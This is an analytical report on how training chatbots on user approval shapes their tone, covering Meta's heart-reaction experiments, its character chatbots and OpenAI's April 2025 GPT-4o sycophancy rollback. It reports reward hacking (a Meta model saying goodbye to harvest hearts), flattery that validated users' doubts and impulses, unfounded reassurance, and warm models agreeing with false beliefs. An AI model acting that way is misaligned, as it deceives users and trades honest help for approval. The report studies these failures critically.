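Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, each version repeatedly wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, and a KL penalty discouraged drift. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

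| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rate of hearts, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a million messages, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The estimated gain ranges from under 1% to about 19% for the moderate version, and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues calculated these ranges as if every prompt were independent, but people who like pressing hearts do so repeatedly, so the true ranges are probably wider.

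The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which are similar to the areas where users had already given most of their heart reactions. A preference concentrated in these conversations can still change the whole product, because the same model also helps people with tasks such as spreadsheets.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only the differences between scores matter. The helpfulness model used the Bradley–Terry formula, so the moderate version's drop of 0.07 suggests that annotators would choose the baseline's reply over the moderate version's about 52% of the time. For the aggressive version, which dropped by 0.25, the figure would be about 56%.

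Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and did not rise further when the weight tripled. The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too favourable, especially to the aggressive version. These losses don't prove that users' wishes conflict with good answers, because training can make only a limited number of changes, and those made to earn hearts leave fewer for the other goals.

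Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the three versions, so the test did not show whether more hearts kept more people using the product. Their earlier analysis implies that the effect would be close to zero. The aggressive version raised the share of hearted messages by 0.028 percentage points, which would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to stay. The real effect could be larger if many users who never press the heart also enjoyed the new tone.

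### What the better-loved replies were like

Han and colleagues read the replies and found that the most visible change was a "more positive and bubbly" tone. Sentiment analysis software also rated the replies as more positive, and they contained more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed, so longer answers do not explain the extra hearts.

One printed comparison shows replies to a user who has just said thank you. In the baseline reply, the chatbot tells the user to take care and have a wonderful rest of the day. In the higher-scoring reply, it wishes them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity" and adds "Keep smiling!" The second reply is warmer and more humanlike, although the chatbot makes no claim about its own feelings. Some of the replies that the reward model scored highest came closer to expressing a bond with the user. In one, the chatbot said "I'm here for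 you" and "know you're loved". In another, it used street slang to urge someone to leave "the thug life" behind, which shows that the reward model could give high scores to a strong persona as well as to sweetness.

In another comparison, a user says that their day is going badly. Both replies express sympathy and offer to listen. The baseline ends by asking "What's on your mind?", while the better-scoring reply instead says that tough times are temporary and introduces a list of resources. The list could be valuable to somebody in danger, but it might feel impersonal to somebody who has had an argument at work.

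Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to wind conversations down. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The model learned this association without learning when a goodbye was appropriate. In one example, a user says hello, and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish, and the aggressive version says goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and give "Bye! Sending Love!" as the typical phrase.

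The chatbot had therefore become warmer in its wording while doing less to keep a conversation going. A chatbot seeking a relationship would ask about the user and try to learn more. Training on heart reactions instead favoured warm messages that asked little, probably because people often press the heart as they leave. If Meta had trained on continued conversation, as Chai did, the chatbot would presumably have asked more follow-up questions. Two kinds of approval can push the same behaviour in opposite directions, so it is too general to say that training on approval makes chatbots more humanlike.

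The goodbyes also allow a rough check on the odds formula, which greatly overstated the effect of increasing the weight on hearts, at least for this habit. In the moderate version, the odds of a reply containing "bye" were about 2.8 times the baseline's. Tripling the weight on hearts triples the effective gap, so the formula predicts a multiplier of 2.8³, or about 22, which would put "bye" in around 14% of replies. The actual share was 2.8%. Other rewards worked against the change, and the training method differed from the one the formula describes. A goodbye is also out of place in most replies, so the preference for it did not stay constant.

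The reward model predicted hearts fairly well in the test. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 10% and 28%. A more accurate predictor would not have prevented the goodbyes, because goodbyes did attract hearts.

### Meta's character chatbots

A second team at Meta has published a much longer record of optimising for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. This team aimed for a humanlike style from the start. They contrast their product with assistants that aim to know everything, and say that social chatbots should offer "engaging, human-like conversations".

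Seven of the eight versions that came after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the chatbots, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they used them if they used them at all. Nie and colleagues give formulas for both but don't say which activity they counted.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models that predicted users' own reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, but decided that these were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They found four problems:

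- People often ignore a clarifying question and give their thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to answer at length instead of asking.
- Thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end of conversations, where compliments and wishes for a good night are common.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model can score well by recognising the activity.
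- A reward model may respond to the user's earlier mood rather than to the latest reply.

The second problem resembles what Han and colleagues found with hearts. Both teams worked at Meta, so the confirmation is not fully independent, but it comes from a different product and a different signal. In the end, Nie and colleagues used only the predictions for thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation, and only to help choose which drafted replies to train the model on.

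The chatbots grew more cheerful even though annotators, rather than users, supplied the main reward, and the team monitored emojis, reply length and stock phrases to stop the model from relying on them. Between the first version and the fifteenth, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share containing an emoji more than tripled. Preachy replies became less common.

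Cheerfulness can explain only part of the rise in engagement. Over the same period the chatbots also became better at staying in character, wrongly refused fewer requests and gained the ability to send pictures. In one test, letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7% on its own. The training also seems to have reduced the models' general ability. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a difficult maths benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that the team had started from.

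Version 12 was optimised too far. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high win rate. Yet people did not use the chatbots more regularly, and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also jumped, and the team changed its annotator instructions to reduce it. Emojis alone probably didn't put users off, though, because their use had already spiked in version 11, when depth rose by 18%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

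A humanlike habit can spread through training even when nothing rewards it directly. In a small experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so the scores could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team thinks this happened because models copy the style of the conversation so far, and these conversations already contained emojis.

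### What OpenAI and Meta disclose

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about the update it withdrew in April 2025, that user feedback such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helps teach its models how to behave. It promised to change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and it began to suggest breaks during long sessions. But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that satisfied users will subscribe.

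The gap between conversation length and retention at Chai suggests that a developer can't raise return visits simply by dragging out conversations. But a return visit counts as a success whether the user comes back because the chatbot explained their lab results clearly or because they miss its company. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendlier versions increased attachment without improving wellbeing, so a company guided by return visits alone could favour them and believe it was measuring usefulness.

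The August post says OpenAI "changed how we use feedback" but doesn't say what changed. It doesn't explain whether return visits are part of the training reward or only inform decisions about which version to release. It also says the company is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, but doesn't describe the measure.

The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted on a personal notes page, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two replies. ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day. People involved in the training said OpenAI called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". The article links the method to a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referred to user signals. Fortune (2025) dates his "code red" memo, which told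 staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, to early December 2025.

Choices between two replies avoid some of the trouble that Meta had with hearts and thumbs. Both replies come at the same point in the same conversation, so the topic, the user's mood or an approaching goodbye can't explain why the user chose one over the other. A preference for a friendlier manner would still affect the choice. The Journal also reports that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. Users were evidently rewarding something those tests didn't measure, which could have been friendliness, but could also have been clearer writing or better everyday advice.

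Meta has published far more about its methods, but neither paper gives the strength of the KL penalty or the underlying retention and engagement rates. Han and colleagues also removed the numbers from the chart behind the 0.95 correlation. Both teams measured how positive the replies sounded, but neither measured how often the chatbot claimed feelings or tried to form a bond, or whether its users were better off.

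## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its aftermath

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI had used user approval both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the update. The documented fault was sycophancy, and neither OpenAI nor the reporters who investigated the case measured whether the replies had become more humanlike. ChatGPT's default manner became warmer later that year, after users who missed GPT-4o complained that its successor was cold.

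### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April 2025 describe "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The rollout had begun the day before. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that users complained on social media that weekend about the model's overly positive, excitable personality. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes an exchange in which a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

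People mocked the model's flattery, but OpenAI also found that it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday 27 April, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

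### What OpenAI states and what it suspects

In its 2 May account, OpenAI is definite about what happened but tentative about why. It says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, offline tests had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no launch test specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and now calls that the wrong decision.

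OpenAI calls its explanation of why the model became sycophantic an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user ratings "likely" made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

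A small calculation shows how changes that seem harmless separately could do this. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a candid one on the primary signal but three points higher on predicted thumbs. (OpenAI has not disclosed its actual weights, so these numbers are invented.)

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Flattering reply's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.6 |
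| 80% | 20% | −0.2 |
| 70% | 30% | +0.2 |

Starting from the weights in the first row, a single ten-point change would leave the candid reply ahead, but two such changes together would make training start to favour flattery. A team that tested each change separately would not see the reversal.

OpenAI had been more definite in its first post, earlier the same week, when it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In staff comments collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If that message contributed to the sycophancy, training on ratings explains less of it. OpenAI reported no test in either post that removed one component at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings remains unknown.

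### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, but others were anonymous, so outsiders can't check much of what they said.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 and that some colleagues couldn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, according to the investigation, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Engineers produced many candidate updates, picked the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. OpenAI released a version that staff called HH. Four employees said users had preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

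The investigation doesn't give the size of HH's lead or show that return visits were the deciding factor. OpenAI's account is compatible with the employees', since its A/B tests also measure usage patterns. When asked about engagement, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong repeated the company's view that return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

The two accounts differ more on the warnings. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection. But the employees'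 version suggests staff had identified the problem more clearly than OpenAI's post implies.

Some staff had also warned before the April update that relying too heavily on users' choices could make the model unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal report on Altman's "code red" memo (reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). People who worked on GPT-4o said engineers continued because the model was so popular, and one called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump. OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from influencing future models too much.

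OpenAI had released at least one earlier update because users preferred it, without being able to explain its appeal. In its release note for 12 August 2024, the company wrote that users "tend to prefer" a new version of GPT-4o, but acknowledged that it couldn't yet say exactly how the replies differed.

### Why the test missed it

Because ratings had already shaped the training, the A/B test could show that users disliked a version, but not that a version had learned to please them. Yet the public reaction was very different from the test result. The people who complained may have had different tastes from the average tester, or praise may have lost its appeal once people saw how freely ChatGPT gave it. A user might believe a compliment on a business idea until seeing ChatGPT praise soggy cereal. OpenAI's explanation that it neglected how conversations "evolve over time" fits the second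 possibility, although the company published no data on how ratings changed over those days.

Average ratings also hide rare harm. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. If an update raised the number to 90, the increase could easily be due to chance, and the average rating would hardly change. OpenAI says only that its test group included a small number of users.

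### A sycophantic model with fewer emojis

OpenAI withdrew the most sycophantic version and restored one from late March, known internally as GG, for hundreds of millions of users. It described GG's replies as "more balanced", but its chief executive, Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

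GG also shows why sycophancy and a chatty style need separate measures. According to the release notes, the January update made GPT-4o "a bit more enthusiastic" in its use of emojis, while the March update made it slightly more concise and reduced its emoji use. A company that tracked exclamation marks and emojis could have concluded in March that its chatbot was becoming more restrained.

Some of what Model Behavior disliked in HH, such as its eagerness to keep talking, is humanlike as well as sycophantic. Users' approval could therefore plausibly have made the model both more humanlike and more agreeable. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence that approval affects a model's manner, because its researchers compared the wording of models trained with and without that signal.

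The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases are a reason to take validation seriously, but they don't measure the effect of the April update, which was live for only a few days. Reporters also can't tell from such cases how many people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI told the Journal that it is still unclear to what extent AI causes these crises.

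### Changes to launch review

OpenAI's most important promise in May 2025 was to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is a matter of judgment. Under that rule, the testers' unease about HH could have stopped it. OpenAI also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
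- give hands-on testing more weight and improve its A/B tests
- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

There is some evidence that the first of these happened. Fla reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses* that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery when it made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025. OpenAI has done less well on its promise about limitations. The release notes for changes of tone on 22 January, 10 February and 16 March 2026 describe improvements and mention no drawbacks. They also record no launch that OpenAI blocked because of a model's personality, although a blocked version might never appear in public notes.

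Evidence about users' wellbeing took longer to affect the product. After OpenAI's joint study with MIT found that the heaviest users fared worst, safety researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea made no progress for months, and three employees said that some colleagues had considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025, after reports of severe effects on some users. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but OpenAI had applied a different standard to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it added to the training rewards before it had any launch test for the sycophancy they might encourage.

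### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable", and immediately cut off access to the old model. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history. In a Reddit Q&A, one user told Altman that strong bonds with GPT-4o were "a measure of success" and that the upgrade had killed off a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

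Altman admitted that OpenAI had "screwed some things up" but told Platformer that only "a very small percentage" of users were in parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds) with its models. The company later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people, who could produce a large protest despite being a small share of users.

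The protesters were self-selected, since people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post. The protesters also had several complaints. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style and also wanted more time to move creative work to another model. Losing a familiar tool overnight would annoy many people, even those with no strong feelings about its tone. Those who did miss the tone may have missed the warmth, the flattery or both.

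*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found a similar division on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. The researchers searched posts from July to December 2025 for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. Many users found the praise irritating, especially at the start of a reply, and one wanted ChatGPT to "just answer the damn question directly". Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, looked for affirmation and valued it. The study can't show how common either view is, because the search terms selected people who were already discussing sycophancy, but it does show that a single default would disappoint some users.

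OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because GPT-4o had returned only for paying subscribers, who had to select it in place of the default. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to recreate the model. Developers could still use the original through OpenAI's API.

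### Warmer defaults and adjustable tone

OpenAI began making GPT-5 friendlier within weeks of its launch. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier* attributes the change to a perception that the model was formal and distant. The update added phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", which resemble the opening praise that irritated some of the Reddit users.

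In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In the same month, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with a section on real-world ties. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

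GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the most-used version as "warmer by default and more conversational". The company later said that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2. This is the clearest evidence in this episode that user approval made ChatGPT's default manner more humanlike. OpenAI attributes the influence to complaints and product decisions, and doesn't say whether ratings used in training also contributed.

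An example OpenAI published with GPT-5.1 shows how easily warmth can affect content. A user who has spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that "most people probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1 replies, "Hey — no, they didn't," which is more comforting but also more certain than the chatbot could be. It adds that most people "would crumble a bit" and that the user handled it, though the user hasn't described how the meeting went. GPT-5 also praises the user for carrying on, so the replies differ only in degree. Still, OpenAI chose GPT-5.1's reply to advertise a better tone, even though it comforts the user partly with a claim it has no evidence for.

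OpenAI also let users choose from styles including Friendly, Professional, Candid, Quirky and Efficient (previously called Robot). Some could also adjust warmth and emoji use directly. These settings fit the evidence that tastes differ, since people who want plain answers can get them without making the chatbot less friendly for others. But OpenAI still has to choose a default, and users who choose more warmth may also get a chatbot that agrees with them more, unless OpenAI has separated the two.

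The release notes for 2026 record repeated adjustments to the default:

| Date | Change that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant is more conversational and adapts its tone to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant is "more measured and grounded in tone" |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
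| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant is more natural in everyday conversation and less often too long |

These changes don't amount to a steady increase in warmth. Teasers invite another message, so a company that maximised conversation length would have had a reason not to make the March correction. OpenAI doesn't explain how its model came to use teasers.

User approval remains important to OpenAI. In the December 2025 memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wanted ChatGPT to lead LM Arena, the model-comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, which lets it make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. In August 2026 the company added guidance to the Model Spec on how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which a sycophantic model would accept.

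GPT-6 began rolling out to ordinary ChatGPT chats on 7 October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from late September to 30 October announce no change to the default tone, but they introduce "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. From 28 October, some American subscribers could let their dots text them updates unprompted. If OpenAI still treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, it will have to distinguish users who return on their own from those who return because the chatbot texted them.

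## Whether ratings are the main cause of humanlike behaviour

No published experiment measures how much of chatbots' humanlike behaviour comes from user approval. Chatbots seem to acquire much of their manner after they have learned from general text, but training on ratings is only one of several methods developers use at that stage. When researchers trained a model further on ordinary preference data, its tone became less humanlike. Written instructions and the user's own words can also change a chatbot's manner without any training.

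On one definition, ratings are the main cause of humanlike behaviour if most of it would disappear without them. Suppose a company built two versions of a chatbot from the same text, examples and instructions, but used ratings to train only one. If the version without ratings turned out nearly as chatty, ratings would be a minor cause of the chattiness, even if users liked it.

### The rival causes

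| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Human-written training text | The style appears before any later training and is similar at every company |
| Example dialogues | The style appears once the model has trained on examples, and resembles that of whoever wrote them |
| Deliberate character design | Companies differ, and a chatbot's manner changes when its maker's plans change |
| System prompts | The same model changes its manner as soon as its instructions change |
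| The user's manner | The same model behaves differently with different users and changes during a conversation |
| Ratings | The style grows with the weight on approval and takes whatever form raters reward |

A model can learn to sound like a person from its training text, since almost everyone who writes "I" has a body, a childhood and opinions. A model that only imitated this text would often claim to have them too. But in preliminary tests for *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's models often denied having feelings when asked directly about their inner states. Few people write such denials about themselves, so developers probably trained the models to produce them. Later training can therefore remove humanlike behaviour as well as add it.

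Example dialogues are sample conversations used to train a model to answer a user instead of just continuing a text. People write some, and other models generate the rest. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, warn that a model trained on another model's writing may pick up its values. A chatty style could spread this way from one company's models to another's without anyone rating a reply.

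One cause can also act through another. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI designed GPT-5.1 to be warmer, so user approval shaped its character whether or not its training used ratings. A model that has learned friendliness from ratings might also write the example dialogues used to train its successor. The successor would then keep much of the ratings' effect even if its own training used none.

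### Signs that later training adds the style

Chatbot replies score lower on HumT, the measure of humanlike tone, than people's answers to the same prompts, but higher than web text. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference from web text to post-training, the stages after a model has learned from general text. These stages use both example dialogues and ratings.

However, some of the difference may come from the conversation itself, since a reply to a question about a boiler naturally contains "you" and "I", while a web page about boilers isn't addressed to anyone in particular. The comparison with human answers avoids this problem and gives the opposite impression, because a model that perfectly imitated people answering questions would sound more human than these chatbots did. A fairer test would give the same questions to a model before and after each stage of training.

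Arora and colleagues provide a rough version of that test. They had models write about political issues and counted how often the texts expressed each of 15 values, such as empathy, humour and honesty. After learning only from general text, the open model OLMo-2 expressed each value in 1.9% of its texts on average. The figure rose to 2.8% after training on example dialogues and was 2.7% in the finished model, which had also been trained on preferences. In this case, the examples seem to have mattered more than the preferences. But the 15 values also include legality and violence, and an essay on cryptocurrency is weak evidence of how a chatbot would talk to a lonely user.

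Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots have become more relationship-seeking over time. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 graded how relationship-seeking each reply was from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with an uncertainty range of 0.69 to 1.21. In their tests of a steering vector, a full dose raised a model's score by about 2.4 points, so the yearly rise equals roughly 0.4 of a dose, although a different model graded the steering tests.

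This rise is consistent with ratings making models friendlier, but other changes in what developers do could also explain it. The analysis doesn't measure how heavily each company relied on ratings. It accounts for differences between models and between prompts but not between developers, so the average could rise partly because companies with warmer chatbots released more of the later models. The prompts also came from a set that language models had written to test for relationship-seeking. Some asked a model how it would respond in a given situation, and its answer may differ from what it does in a real conversation.

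### What ordinary preference data teach

The most direct evidence against ratings as the main cause comes from models that Cheng and colleagues trained. They trained DumT, a version of Llama 3 8B, to sound less human, and trained a comparison version on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs.

On 3,565 test prompts, the version trained on random pairs sounded less human than the original, and DumT sounded the least human of the three. Cheng and colleagues had not selected the random pairs for tone, so that version most likely learned the raters' slight preference for plainer replies.

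The experiment measured only the effect of adding more preference data to a finished chatbot, because Llama 3 had already been through Meta's own post-training. The preference data may also be very different from the live reactions that companies now collect.

The training took three hours on a single graphics processor. If tone is this easy to change, a company that wanted a plainer chatbot could probably make one cheaply. Companies whose chatbots remain chatty may want them that way or may not have tested a plainer version.

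Cheng and colleagues report that DumT kept its quality because it scored higher overall than the original model on RewardBench, and about the same as the version trained on random pairs. But RewardBench tests whether a model favours the better of two existing answers, not whether it writes good ones. Its results also depend partly on style. In one set of maths problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones, so a model that had learned to avoid "I" could do well there without being better at maths.

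DumT did worse than the original model in the Chat part because the answers marked as correct there are more humanlike. A developer who chose between versions by their Chat scores could therefore end up with a friendlier model without consulting any users. Choosing by scores on the maths problems would produce a plainer model, so benchmarks don't consistently favour either style.

Arora and colleagues combined four public collections of preference data and used a language model to label the values each reply expressed. In 66,509 pairs, only one reply showed empathy, and that reply won 31,157 times, or 47%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this means the empathetic reply's reward was about 0.13 lower. In the equivalent pairs for humour, the humorous reply won 46% of the time, and replies labelled as engaging won almost exactly half of theirs. A reward model trained on these choices would be unlikely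 to make a chatbot warmer.

The empathy labels are unreliable, though. When people checked a sample, they saw empathy in only 38% of the replies the model had labelled empathetic. Arora and colleagues think this is because people expect some empathy from every chatbot and notice it only when it is unusually strong. Two of the four collections also focus on harmful requests, where a sympathetic tone may matter less than whether the chatbot should help at all.

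These findings are stronger evidence against paid annotators' choices as the source of humanlike behaviour than against live feedback. Meta's chatbot became bubblier when the company trained it on heart reactions, which people gave most often in companionable conversations. Whether ratings are the main cause may therefore depend on whether a company relies on annotators or on its users' reactions.

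### Humanlike behaviour as a side effect

Arora and colleagues also tested whether training a model to express one value would change the rest of its behaviour. They trained 15 versions of each of eight open models, one for each value. Training always rewarded the reply that expressed the chosen value, even if the original raters had preferred the other reply. They then used a system prompt to instruct each trained model to express the same value.

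All the resulting models, even those trained for deception or violence, showed more empathy and validation than the originals. Models trained for open-mindedness were among the most empathetic, and one trained for humour was more inclined to claim a physical form. A developer who wanted only to make a chatbot more honest or more curious might therefore also make it more humanlike.

But this experiment can't show whether ratings have the same effect, because the team reversed many of them. The team also compared the new models only with the originals. If 15 such different values all increase empathy and validation, the cause may be something the models shared, such as further training on the same kinds of conversation or an instruction to express a value. A version trained on random pairs, like the one Cheng and colleagues made, would have helped separate these explanations.

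Some humanlike behaviours increased, but the models expressed fewer desires of their own than before. Arora and colleagues attribute this decrease to the original models' already high scores, but a high starting point wouldn't explain why a score fell rather than stayed the same. Training can evidently make a chatbot more attentive to the user but less inclined to talk about what it wants.

Training for warmth can have more serious side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's warm models made more errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. According to Arora and colleagues, the errors appeared in tests of general knowledge, medicine and common misconceptions. The models learned from existing replies that a language model had rewritten to sound warmer, and no user had rated the rewritten replies. A chatbot could therefore become sycophantic by training on example dialogues written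 to sound kind, even if users' ratings never rewarded sycophancy.

The models that Arora and colleagues trained scored almost the same in general knowledge and maths as before, which seems to conflict with the warmth study. One possible reason is that exam questions give a model little opportunity to be sympathetic, whereas comfort and accuracy can conflict in a reply to a sad or mistaken user. The training also differed, because Arora and colleagues used existing replies instead of rewriting each one in a warmer style. A developer who checks a warmer model only with exam questions could miss the errors that matter most to people seeking support.

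### What instructions and users can change

System prompts have a large effect on finished models. In one finished Mistral model, training alone raised the average share of texts expressing a chosen value from 2.8% to 4.5%. An instruction to express the value raised it to 42.9% without any training. Models that had learned only from general text barely responded to instructions, so system prompts seem to get much of their influence on a chatbot's manner from post-training.

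The same instruction, such as a system prompt asking for friendliness, can also affect models by different amounts. Kirk and colleagues wrote instructions meant to match the doses of their steering vector. One full step towards relationship-seeking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 1.8 points out of ten, but GPT-4o's by only 0.8.

Instructions can change how humanlike a model seems to users. Ibrahim and colleagues built AnthroBench, a test that counts 14 humanlike behaviours in simulated conversations. To check that the counts matched people's impressions, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one system prompt that encouraged the behaviours and another that discouraged them, and had 1,101 people talk to one version or the other for 10 to 20 minutes. On average, participants rated the first version's humanlikeness at 4 out of 5 and the second's at 3.25. Both versions used the same underlying model,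 so differences in the ratings or text used to train it can't explain the gap.

Users can have as much influence as the company's instructions. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, when a simulated user asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points. The trend across companies would take about four years to produce the same shift. An ordinary Llama model was similarly easy to shift. However, the requests were explicit ("talk to me like we're close friends"), and most users probably influence a chatbot more gradually.

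In AnthroBench, a simulated user started conversations with four chatbots about friendship, life coaching, careers and everyday planning. All four were most humanlike when the subject was friendship or life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. Annotators who judge only the opening reply can't reward or penalise what appears later. Ratings might still have caused these behaviours indirectly, if they rewarded a friendly opening and the model learned to be friendly in general.

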